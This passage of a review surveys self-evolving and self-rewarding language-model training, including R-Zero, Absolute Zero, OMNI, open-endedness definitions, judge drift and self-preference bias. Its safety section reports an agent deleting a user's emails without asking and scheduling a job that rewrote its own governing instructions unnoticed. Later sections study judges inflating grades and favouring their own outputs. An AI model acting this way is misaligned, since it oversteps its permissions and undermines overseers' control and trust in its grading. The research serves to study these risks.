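| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The two references give different figures for label accuracy, but both show it falling steadily in the two-model system. Benchmark scores rose for three rounds during this fall and dropped only in the fourth, so the scores alone would not have shown the problem until then. The single model did worse throughout, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it was overconfident about its own questions.

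Bad labels may not fully explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when about 71 per cent of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data may also reduce a model's variety or amplify its biases. In VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, Huang acknowledged that the decline in label quality is a fundamental problem for self-evolving systems.

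Training scores can't show whether the solver is getting better or worse. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) builds on R-Zero and plots the solver's reward during training. The reward drops sharply each time a new batch of questions arrives because the questions are harder, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the solver has become worse.

### Absolute Zero checks answers by running code

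Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also use no human-written training questions, but they let a Python interpreter decide which answers are correct. A single model proposes tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
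- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program give a particular output.
- **Induction:** write a program that fits a set of examples, including some that the model hasn't seen.

When the model proposes a program and an input, Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. It also runs code to check the solver's answers. In an abduction task, for example, any input that produces the required output is correct, even if it differs from the proposer's.

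The proposer's reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise equals one minus the solver's success rate. The proposer earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right one time in eight, and 0.5 for one that it gets right half the time. R-Zero's reward peaks at an even split, but rare successes are safer to learn from here because Python has confirmed them.

Zhao and colleagues gave the system one example to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 5.0 points on coding benchmarks and 15.2 on mathematics. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model trained by a comparable method, although the earlier models had used thousands of human-chosen problems. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at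 14 billion.

Python keeps the answer key correct in every round, but it doesn't measure whether a task is worth solving or check the model's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues occasionally found what they called concerning chains of thought in a version based on Llama 3.1, and said the method needed further work on safety.

A reliable answer key doesn't guarantee the larger gain either. Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model, and R-Zero averaged 49.9 on mathematics to Absolute Zero's 46.4. This may be because R-Zero trained the model on mathematics, while Absolute Zero trained it on code. Absolute Zero did better on the general-reasoning tests with one of the other models, 16.0 to 11.1.

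### Later systems

Several later systems are designed to provide a check that works beyond code. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model, the proposer, writes questions, and another, the solver, answers them using a search engine. Both start from the same base model and use no human-written training questions or answers. As the solver improves, the proposer receives less reward for simple questions, so it shifts to questions that take more steps of searching and reasoning. The retrieved documents serve as an anchor because the models can't change them, though the documents can be wrong.

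Other methods change how the system chooses questions. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) applies R-Zero's framework to questions about images that may require tools. It criticises the uncertainty reward because a solver's confusion doesn't show that a question requires a tool, or that practising on it would teach the solver to use one. A question can also confuse a solver because it is badly worded rather than difficult.

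*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. Suppose four versions each answer a question ten times. In one case, two versions always answer 12 and the other two always answer 15. In another, every version answers 12 six times and 15 four times. R-Zero's reward would be high in both cases, at 1 and 0.8. The added reward distinguishes them because the versions' most common answers differ only in the first case. If all the versions share a mistake, they will agree on it, and the added reward won't favour the question.

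*Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses a diagnosis to guide which questions the challenger writes, but keeps the uncertainty reward, which is highest when half of the solver's answers agree. Better guidance could make the practice questions more relevant without making the pseudo-labels more accurate.

Huang and colleagues limited R-Zero to problems with clear right answers, and saw creative writing and dialogue as a major obstacle. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play without training data to this kind of open-ended writing. *J-Zero* (2026) evolves a judge together with the challenger and solver, and trains on preference labels that the system makes itself. Absolute Zero can check the solver's answers by running a program, but J-Zero has no equivalent check, so if its judge comes to prefer the solver's mistakes, training on the preference labels will reinforce them.

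## Judging what is interesting: people, models and open-endedness

A system that invents its own problems can keep producing new ones forever without producing any that people would want solved. Television static is the standard example of worthless novelty. On a screen of 10,000 black or white pixels, two random frames differ in about 5,000 places. A search that compared frames pixel by pixel would therefore rate each frame as very different from all the earlier ones, even though a person watching would be bored within seconds.

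One way to exclude random noise, which an agent can't learn to predict, is to keep only tasks on which the agent makes progress. Many of the remaining tasks are still trivial. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns, each of which it can learn. Formulas for interestingness have tended to fail in a similar way, because a search finds outputs that fit the formula but that people find boring. People can recognise an interesting output without a formula, and language models may have learned some of that ability from human writing.

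### Picbreeder and selection by people

Picbreeder is a website where visitors breed pictures. It shows 15 at a time, the visitor picks the most appealing, and the site mutates and recombines them to make the next 15. Visitors can publish a picture, and others can continue from it. By May 2012, visitors had published over 8,000 pictures, according to *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (Woolley, 2012). A skull took 74 generations of selection, a butterfly 90 and a car 106. Visitors chose the intermediate pictures because they liked them, and those pictures gave little hint of what they would lead to.

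Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, made such pictures the target of an automatic search that used the same evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder but rewarded similarity to the finished picture. In twenty runs of 30,000 generations each, the search never reproduced the skull. The comparison somewhat favors people, because nobody had asked the visitors for that particular skull, and they might have failed too. But the failure does show that resemblance to a skull is a poor guide to the steps that lead to one.

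People also get tired, so a typical session of selecting by hand lasts only 10 to 20 generations. Woolley and Stanley therefore left most of the exploring to novelty search. Their program shows the user the paths of 12 maze robots. The user selects the promising robots and chooses one of three next steps: a single round of breeding, a search for robots that finish closer to the exit, or a novelty search that starts from the selected robots and runs until it has found at least 12 behaviours new to the session.

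Six people with experience with evolutionary algorithms each solved Lehman and Stanley's medium and hard mazes five times. The table gives the average, over 30 runs per method, of the number of robots tested before a solution appeared.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Human selection with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Fitness search, rewarding closeness to the exit | 55,066 | Solved in only 4 of 30 runs |
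| Fitness search, rewarding progress along the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |

The users had the advantage of seeing the way through the maze. For the comparison in the last row, Woolley and Stanley gave a fitness search the same information by rewarding robots for passing waypoints on the route, and it still needed more than three times as many tests. They suggest that people also notice signs that are hard to score, such as a smooth path or a pointless loop. The users made about 30 choices per run and finished in five to seven minutes on average, faster than the automatic searches.

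The users did have a goal, though, and they could take in the whole maze at a glance. The experiment is good evidence that people can spot steps towards something they understand. It is weaker evidence about their taste when they have no goal. (Woolley's dissertation reports that human selection also speeded up the evolution of a controller for a simulated octopus arm, which is a harder task but still has a goal.)

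A user's standard may also change with what appears on the screen. Woolley and Stanley consider this an advantage, because the user can drop a plan and pursue something unexpected. The criterion then depends partly on past outputs, even when a person applies it.

### OMNI: language models choose the tasks

Zhang and colleagues replaced the person with a language model. Their method, OMNI, chooses which tasks an agent should practise. It measures learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on each task. It then gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to pick which of the others people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the practice weight of the remaining, boring tasks by 0.001, so if two tasks show equal progress and only one is interesting, the agent practises that one 1,000 times as often.

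One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood, and added 90 boring ones that changed only the quantity, such as collecting five pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time. These are medians over ten runs:

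| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks | Interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 10% | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 52% | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 14 | 78% | 82 |

OMNI did almost as well as a version that used the researchers' own list of interesting tasks, but the language model only had to recognise repetition. OMNI again beat the alternatives in two further tests, where the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones. These judgements are useful, but most people would agree on them, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would handle harder questions of taste.

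In a simulated kitchen, the language model GPT-4 also invented the tasks and wrote their success conditions. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two when the system added random tasks and chose among them by learning progress. Most of the random tasks were too hard, so GPT-4 may have helped mainly by suggesting feasible tasks.

In OMNI, the language model's weights stay fixed, but its ratings depend on what the agent has already learned, so the criterion is partly computed from the system's own past outputs. Zhang and colleagues warn that a task generator trained to maximise the model's ratings might find tasks that the model wrongly rates as interesting, which would make the ratings unreliable. They propose updating the model with further human judgements as often as necessary.

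### OMNI-EPIC: language models write the tasks

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let language models write whole simulated worlds as computer code. Each round goes like this:

1. The system picks a task from its archive at random and retrieves similar ones, including tasks that agents failed.
2. A language model reads them and proposes a new task that should be interesting and learnable.
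3. A language model writes the code for the world, the reward and the test of success.
4. A further check compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different.
5. An agent trained on a similar task practises the new one. If it fails, the system modifies the task and tries again, up to a limit. The archive then records the task as a success or a failure.

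In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and the system then proposed a bridge with both. Agents completed 16 tasks in that run and failed six, and the system rejected one as uninteresting.

POET's reward for walking never changes, whereas OMNI-EPIC writes a new reward for each task, so it has one fewer fixed criterion to limit drift. Its separate success test offers some protection, because the agent doesn't train on the test and has less opportunity to exploit it. When 50 people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, they agreed with the test 72.7 per cent of the time, but they did not rate how interesting the tasks were.

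Faldor and colleagues measured progress by extending ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of new challenges. Their version counts a task only if a language model also rates it as interesting. OMNI-EPIC scored higher on this measure than versions without the archive or without the interest checks. However, the measure favors systems that use a language model to filter out boring tasks, because it also relies on a language model's ratings.

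The system also beat both alternatives on a measure of variety that did not depend on judging whether tasks were interesting. The researchers placed each task's text and code on a map and counted how many squares the tasks filled. This comparison used longer runs in which they assumed that agents would succeed at every task. It also measured only how different the tasks were, which isn't enough to make an output worthwhile.

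### A definition that depends on the observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict a system's outputs. Suppose the observer has seen the first t outputs and predicts a later one, output T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in that prediction, and let E denote the expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

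The outputs are novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always a later output that they would predict less well.

The outputs are learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, an observer who has seen more of the past always predicts a given future output better.

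The table applies both conditions to simplified systems. The last two error formulas are invented to show the difference between them.

| System | Average error | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, once the observer knows that each pixel is a coin toss | 1 bit per pixel, always | No | No longer |
| A repeating pattern, once the observer has recognised the cycle | 0, always | No | No longer |
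| A system that outruns its observer | T | Yes | No |
| An open-ended system | T − t | Yes | Yes |

Static fails the novelty condition because no frame is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels passes it, but earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. In the third row, later outputs get harder to predict, and studying earlier ones doesn't help. The average Go player may be in this position when watching AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. An expert can still learn from its games.

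Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to show that open-endedness depends on the observer. A mouse might find every design new but could never learn the principles behind the designs. An engineering student would find the designs both new and learnable, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien who already knows everything about aircraft would find nothing new.

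The observer also decides which features matter by choosing how to measure prediction error. For example, a research student reading a series of papers tries to predict the methods and ignores the font. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix this choice before seeing the system, so nobody can call a system open-ended afterwards by picking the features that happened to keep changing.

Both conditions cover an unlimited future, so no experiment can fully confirm them. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to a time limit. AdA, an agent trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training.

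The definition has no separate condition for value. A system that kept discovering new poisons could be open-ended for a chemist who learned from each one. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a system might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins, and they consider steering it towards useful outputs an unsolved problem.

Hughes and colleagues use the term "proxy observer" for an observer inside the system whose judgements guide its search, such as OMNI's language model. Outputs may remain learnable to a proxy with a better memory than people after people can no longer understand them. The system would still be succeeding by the proxy's standard, but it would have become as opaque to people as AlphaZero is to the average player. Hughes and colleagues therefore argue that human observers must come first where safety is concerned.

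### The safety argument

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why it is hard to control what an open-ended search produces:

1. The designers have an ideal objective, which includes not causing harm.
2. The search responds only to the incentives that the designers build into it. In ordinary training, these usually translate the objective directly. In open-ended search, they are a guess about what kind of pressure will eventually lead to it.
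3. Agents that can learn may develop incentives of their own. Evolution rewarded reproduction, for example, and produced humans who use birth control.
4. Small changes early in a search can affect everything that follows, so designers may be unable to predict the results of changing the incentives.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition and add what happens over time:

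5. For an observer whose knowledge stops at time t, later outputs keep getting harder to predict.
6. A safety assessment at time t can use only what the assessors know at that time.
7. The agents and their environment continue to change, so guidance that worked earlier may stop working.
8. It is hard to reproduce a long search or trace a harmful output to its cause, so the assessors may not learn much from a failure.

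It follows that a certificate issued at one time need not cover later outputs. Sheth and colleagues write R_t(A) for the harm that an observer at time t expects from output A, and call the output acceptably safe if R_t(A) ≤ ε. Certification fails if, for some times t < t′ < t*,

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

For instance, assessors might approve a chemistry system after looking at its first hundred compounds, all harmless solvents, and the system might later produce a nerve agent.

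The formula describes this failure but does not show that it will happen. Outputs can become less predictable without becoming more dangerous, as they might in a system that writes ever stranger poems. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Their formula also leaves out what may be the worst case, an output that looks safe at time t but turns out to be dangerous. Both risks in the formula are estimates made at time t, so it covers only later outputs that the observer can already tell would be dangerous.

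Sheth and colleagues cite reports about OpenClaw, a software agent, as early signs of the problem. In one, the agent deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. An agent with a fixed task and a limited memory could have the same serious fault. In another, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks. The second case is closer to criterion drift because the agent altered part of what was meant to guide it.

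### Objections to the safety argument

There is good evidence that open-ended search can find flaws that fixed tests miss, so some researchers see it as a safety tool. Hughes and colleagues describe an automatic search that found ways to beat very strong Go programs, using strategies simple enough for amateurs to copy. Ordinary self-play had not removed the weakness. But people still have to repair the flaws a search finds, and Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit classifier on fooling images for 15 rounds without making it any harder to fool. Using a search to test another system also doesn't show that the search itself is safe to release.

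Sheth and colleagues argue that coordination in a controlled setting is not evidence of safety elsewhere. They are responding to the more optimistic view that agents will learn to cooperate if they interact for long enough, and that safety will emerge without anyone imposing it. Agents can also cooperate in a way that defeats the designers' purpose, as the software tutor and student do when they keep to easy questions.

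Human morality is the best example in favour of emergence, since it arose from a process that rewarded only survival and reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value comes from having escaped those incentives. But this is a single case, and nobody knows whether a second run of evolution would end the same way. Attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in to fix.

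A remaining worry is that tight constraints would remove the benefit of an open-ended search. Sheth and colleagues partly agree, describing a three-way trade-off in which more speed and novelty must mean less safety. They offer little evidence for this. In the maze experiments, a minimal criterion made novelty search more reliable, which suggests that the trade-off is not a general rule.

How much a constraint hinders the search probably depends on what it restricts. Keeping a system in a sandbox, with no access to the outside world, limits what its outputs can do without limiting which ones it can discover. Forbidding whole regions of the search is more likely to block a useful route. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed measuring this effect with an image-evolving system like the Innovation Engine. The search would have to produce good images in wanted categories without ever producing a good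 one in an unwanted category.

### How well models judge research

People can't inspect every output of a fast search, so it matters whether models can judge the outputs' worth instead. Research proposals are a harder test of this than Crafter's repeated tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs whose labels they reported strong confidence in.

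The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts on 55 pairs (60 per cent), compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Guessing would match them on 46 pairs on average, give or take about five, so the model probably did better than chance, but not by much.

Suppose a search uses a judge to pick the best of eight proposals in a knockout tournament. The best proposal has to win three comparisons, so if the judge gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the best proposal wins the tournament 22 per cent of the time. It would win 46 per cent of the time if the judge were right 77 per cent of the time, and 12.5 per cent if the judge tossed a coin. A frozen judge can't drift, but if it starts out as close to guessing as Fable 5 did, freezing it preserves little ability to pick the best proposal.

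Both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more effort. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and could not search the web.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models can propose worthwhile research, a different skill from judging it. Language-model agents read a field's literature up to 2025 and wrote proposals, which the researchers compared with the field's 2026 papers. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents often found the directions that people were working on but were worse at turning them into concrete approaches. This comparison could penalise a good idea that everyone in the field had missed, so experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which was which. Proposals with ideas found in no human paper did worst in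 that review.

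## Language models that grade their own answers

In OMNI, the language model that rates the tasks stays fixed during training. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes and grades the answers, so each round changes how it does both.

### The first experiment

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on human data from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Some of the data showed how to answer instructions, and some showed how to grade answers. They called the resulting model M1. Each later round went like this:

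1. A separate model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote several answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer out of five.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt became a preference pair.
5. DPO trained the model on these pairs, which produced the next model.

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but M1 learned only from the human data. Only M2 and M3 learned from the model's own grades.

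| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| Factual questions (NQ) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

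The win rates come from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Yuan and colleagues also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. In their judgments, as in GPT-4's, later models had a larger advantage over a baseline trained only to answer instructions.

The agreement scores compare the model's grades with human rankings kept out of training, which makes them close to a direct test for drift. Agreement rose, so on this test the grader did not drift. However, most of its skill came from people. Agreement rose from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent after the model saw grading examples, and two rounds of self-grading added only 3 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that those points came from a general improvement in following instructions, since grading also involves following an instruction.

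The test could still miss drift, because M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's. A grader could keep its agreement on the held-out answers while becoming worse at judging the long ones it now had to grade. The longer answers may have been better, or the grader may have overrated length. GPT-4 may overrate length too, and then the win rates would not reveal the problem. Having M1 regrade M3's answers would help show whether the grader had drifted or the model had exploited a flaw the grader had from the start.

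Scores on the other benchmarks fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because the training prompts had little to do with those skills, and they point to similar losses in ordinary training on human feedback. The model also gained little in mathematics and logical reasoning, which suggests that the method mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. The researchers call the results preliminary and leave open whether reward hacking can happen in such a loop.

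### The parts that people supplied

The "self-rewarding" loop was less closed than its name suggests. People wrote the seed data and scoring instructions, and a separate model, Llama 2 70B Chat, wrote the new prompts. An audit for hidden anchors would involve removing or replacing such inputs one at a time.

The scoring instructions had a large effect. Yuan and colleagues tried several versions on the baseline model. The one they chose, which adds a point for each requirement an answer meets, gave 65.1 per cent agreement with human rankings. Another, which asked the model to pick one of five descriptions of quality, gave 26.6 per cent, so far below half that there were probably many ties. The difference between these two versions was more than ten times the gain from self-grading.

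The seed data was used only at the start. It set the first grader's standard, much as folk tunes set the first critics' expectations in Todd and Werner's simulation, but no later round corrected the grader against new human rankings. The tests by GPT-4 and by people were checks on the loop, and would have become anchors only if someone had used the results to change the grader or choose which model to keep.

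### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues' loop trained the model only on its answers, so any improvement in grading was incidental. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, trained both answering and grading. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer 11 times. The average grades determined the preference pairs for answers, as before.

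The model then took a third role, the meta-judge. For each prompt, the system picked the answer whose grades varied most. The meta-judge compared the written judgements of that answer in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and chose the more accurate one each time. The best and worst judgements became a preference pair, so DPO could train the model's judging as well as its answering.

To stop answers from getting longer, the researchers also treated answers with similar scores as equally good. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 5 and the worst scores 3. With a tolerance of 40 per cent of that range, the winner is the shortest answer scoring 4.2 or more, and the loser is the longest answer scoring 3.8 or less.

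Four rounds of self-rewarding with a meta-judge and length control raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent, while the average answer stayed at about 2,000 characters. Without the meta-judge, the same process reached 35.5 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on training the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the scores were 29.1 per cent with the meta-judge and 27.3 per cent without it, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

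The researchers also used a separate reward model, Starling-RM-34B, to choose the answer pairs. The win rate after one round was 24.6 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent for the self-graded version, perhaps because Starling scored long answers higher. So an outside judge can produce worse results than the model's own grading, even before training begins to over-optimise against a frozen reward model.

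It is less clear that the judge improved. The final judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4 per cent of 170 pairs of answers, compared with 53.0 per cent without judge training and 56.0 per cent for the original model. Chance alone can move a score on a sample this small by about 4 points. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last. The researchers suspect that the model's answers had become too different from the human-written ones in the test.

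The judge's standard changed over two rounds of judge training. Its average score for answers from the same model, the original Llama, rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7. The meta-judge probably caused this. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. When the scores were equal, it chose the judgement presented first 48 per cent of the time in the first round and 88 per cent in the second.

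This looks like the start of a runaway loop. A mild preference for high grades selected generous judgements, and training on them made the judge more generous. It also strengthened the preference, because the same weights produced both. The loop could not continue much further, since the scale stopped at 5 and the researchers trained the judge in only the first two of the four rounds.

Higher grades are not in themselves drift, since adding half a point to every answer would leave the ranking unchanged. But as grades approach the maximum of 5, good and excellent answers begin to tie. The judge avoided some ties by giving scores such as 4.75, although its instructions specified whole numbers. The researchers still concluded that the rise in grades made it harder for the judge to tell answers apart.

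### Comparing the judge with its predecessor

DPO needs a winner and a loser even when two answers are equally good. The model picks the winner almost arbitrarily in such cases, but training treats the choice as certain. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by checking whether the previous round's model would have ranked the answers in the same order.

They worked with models of about 7 billion parameters, which are poor at grading from written instructions. CREAM therefore scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began. (*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler reward, the log-probability itself.)

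For each prompt, the current and previous models rank the same five answers. Five answers make ten pairs, and Kendall's τ compares the two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

If the models agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, τ is 0.6. CREAM rescales this to a consistency between 0 and 1, C = (τ + 1)/2, which here gives 0.8, and averages it over all prompts. Training then minimises

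C × loss(w beats l) + (1 − C) × loss(l beats w).

This loss is lowest when the DPO margin m between the two answers equals log(C / (1 − C)). With C = 0.8 the target margin is about 1.4, and with C = 0.5 it is zero, so the model learns no preference. Ordinary DPO corresponds to C = 1, where there is no finite target and a wider margin always lowers the loss. Because every pair in a round shares the same C, the method makes training more cautious for all pairs, not just the doubtful ones.

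The table gives average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, science and mathematics after two rounds.

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any self-rewarding | 49.35 | 80.24 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 40.08 | 80.71 |
| Self-rewarding with a penalty for moving away from the reference model | 48.08 | 81.81 |
| CREAM | 50.51 | 83.37 |
| Outside reward model, helped by the tests' own labels | 59.35 | 82.12 |

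The weaker model lost more than 9 points under plain self-rewarding. Its accuracy on the easier of two sets of science questions fell from 60 to 47 per cent. The stronger model hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues' success with 70 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence of what the same loop does to a small model.

The rankings were unstable. Under plain self-rewarding, the average τ between successive versions of Llama 3 was −0.22 and then −0.08, so each version reversed more pairs than it kept. With CREAM, τ was 0.46 and then 0.84. Stable rankings aren't necessarily right, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would have a τ of 1. CREAM's rankings were more accurate than those of plain self-rewarding, but no method ranked more than about 70 per cent of pairs correctly.

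An independent comparison can catch mistakes that two versions of the same model share. After one round, Llama 2 averaged 50.2 when Wang and colleagues measured consistency against the outside reward model, and 48.8 when they measured it against the previous version. For Llama 3, the two comparisons worked about equally well.

### Keeping good and bad answers apart

A self-grading loop can also stall because, as the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and the preferred and rejected answers in each pair become more alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to score the pairs from four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

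DPO learns little from pairs of answers that are near-paraphrases. Each update moves the weights in the direction that makes the preferred answer more probable, minus the direction that makes the rejected answer more probable. The two directions are almost the same here, so they mostly cancel out.

The proposed repair draws losers from the past and winners from a possible future:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all of them.
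2. The current model's best answer becomes the winner, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the loser.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above the winner, it takes the winner's place.
5. DPO trains the current model on the improved pairs.

Each round trains a model twice, so the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method had an AlpacaEval win rate of 29.4 per cent, compared with 19.7 for self-rewarding. Most of the gain came from using the past model's answers as the rejected ones, since doing only that for four rounds gave 29.1 per cent. When the win rate was adjusted for length, adding the future model made more difference, raising it from 25.7 to 27.9 per cent. The unadjusted win rate rose far more on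 Qwen 2.5 7B, from 18.1 to 35.9 per cent, than on Llama 3.1 70B, where it rose from 32.9 to 33.7.

The initial model's answers partly anchor the system, because nothing it produces later can change them. But the current model still grades them. If it had come to overrate long answers, the short answers from the past would easily lose to newer ones, and the method would push length up faster. Average length did end somewhat higher than under ordinary self-rewarding, at 2,063 characters against 1,882. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-grading with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, both methods improved. A 6-billion-parameter judge did about as well as self-grading. Wider gaps between answers therefore did not make up for the weaknesses of the model's own grading.

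### Whether models favour their own text

A model might also overrate text because it wrote it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 2,000 news articles. All three favoured their own summaries over those by people and other models. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the rest with 73.5 per cent accuracy.

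The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries. The pattern held when the models were trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. On one of the two sets of articles, swapping the labels that named each summary's author reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These results suggest that recognition contributes to the preference, although the pairwise choices were sensitive to the order of the summaries. Llama 2 changed 89 per cent of its choices when the two summaries changed places, and GPT-4 changed 25 per cent.

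Later work found a simpler explanation for much of the effect. A model that gets a question wrong may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the votes the judge gave its own answer beyond those it gave the replacement.

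On one mathematics test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 33 per cent against correct ones. It gave other models' wrong answers about 38 per cent, so it had no bias towards itself. Llama 3.3 70B, on a test of general knowledge, gave its own wrong answers 65 per cent and other models' 42 per cent, which leaves a substantial bias. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. It also removed the effect for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on news summaries, where both voted for their own weaker summaries less often than for other models'. (For summaries, GPT-5 supplied most of the verdicts on which was better, so that part of the result depends on another model's taste.)

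Results from newer models are similarly mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own texts 1.09 points higher than others' texts, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. Neither figure is adjusted for differences in quality, and the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

Clear criteria reduce self-preference but don't eliminate it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges requirements that a program could check, such as whether code passes a particular test, and counted how often the judges passed outputs that had failed. If a judge passes 6 per cent of its own failed outputs and 4 per cent of other models', the ratio of the two rates is 1.5.

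On code, GPT-5's self-preference ratio was about 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, and Gemma 3 27B's was 1.0, which means no self-preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, getting 97 per cent of its verdicts right, so its ratio compares two small error rates. GPT-5 may also fail mainly on hard problems, where any judge would struggle to spot its mistakes. But Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after controlling for difficulty and the judge's quality. It was much stronger when judges compared two outputs directly than when they checked one output against a list. A vote among five judges from different families reduced but did not eliminate it.

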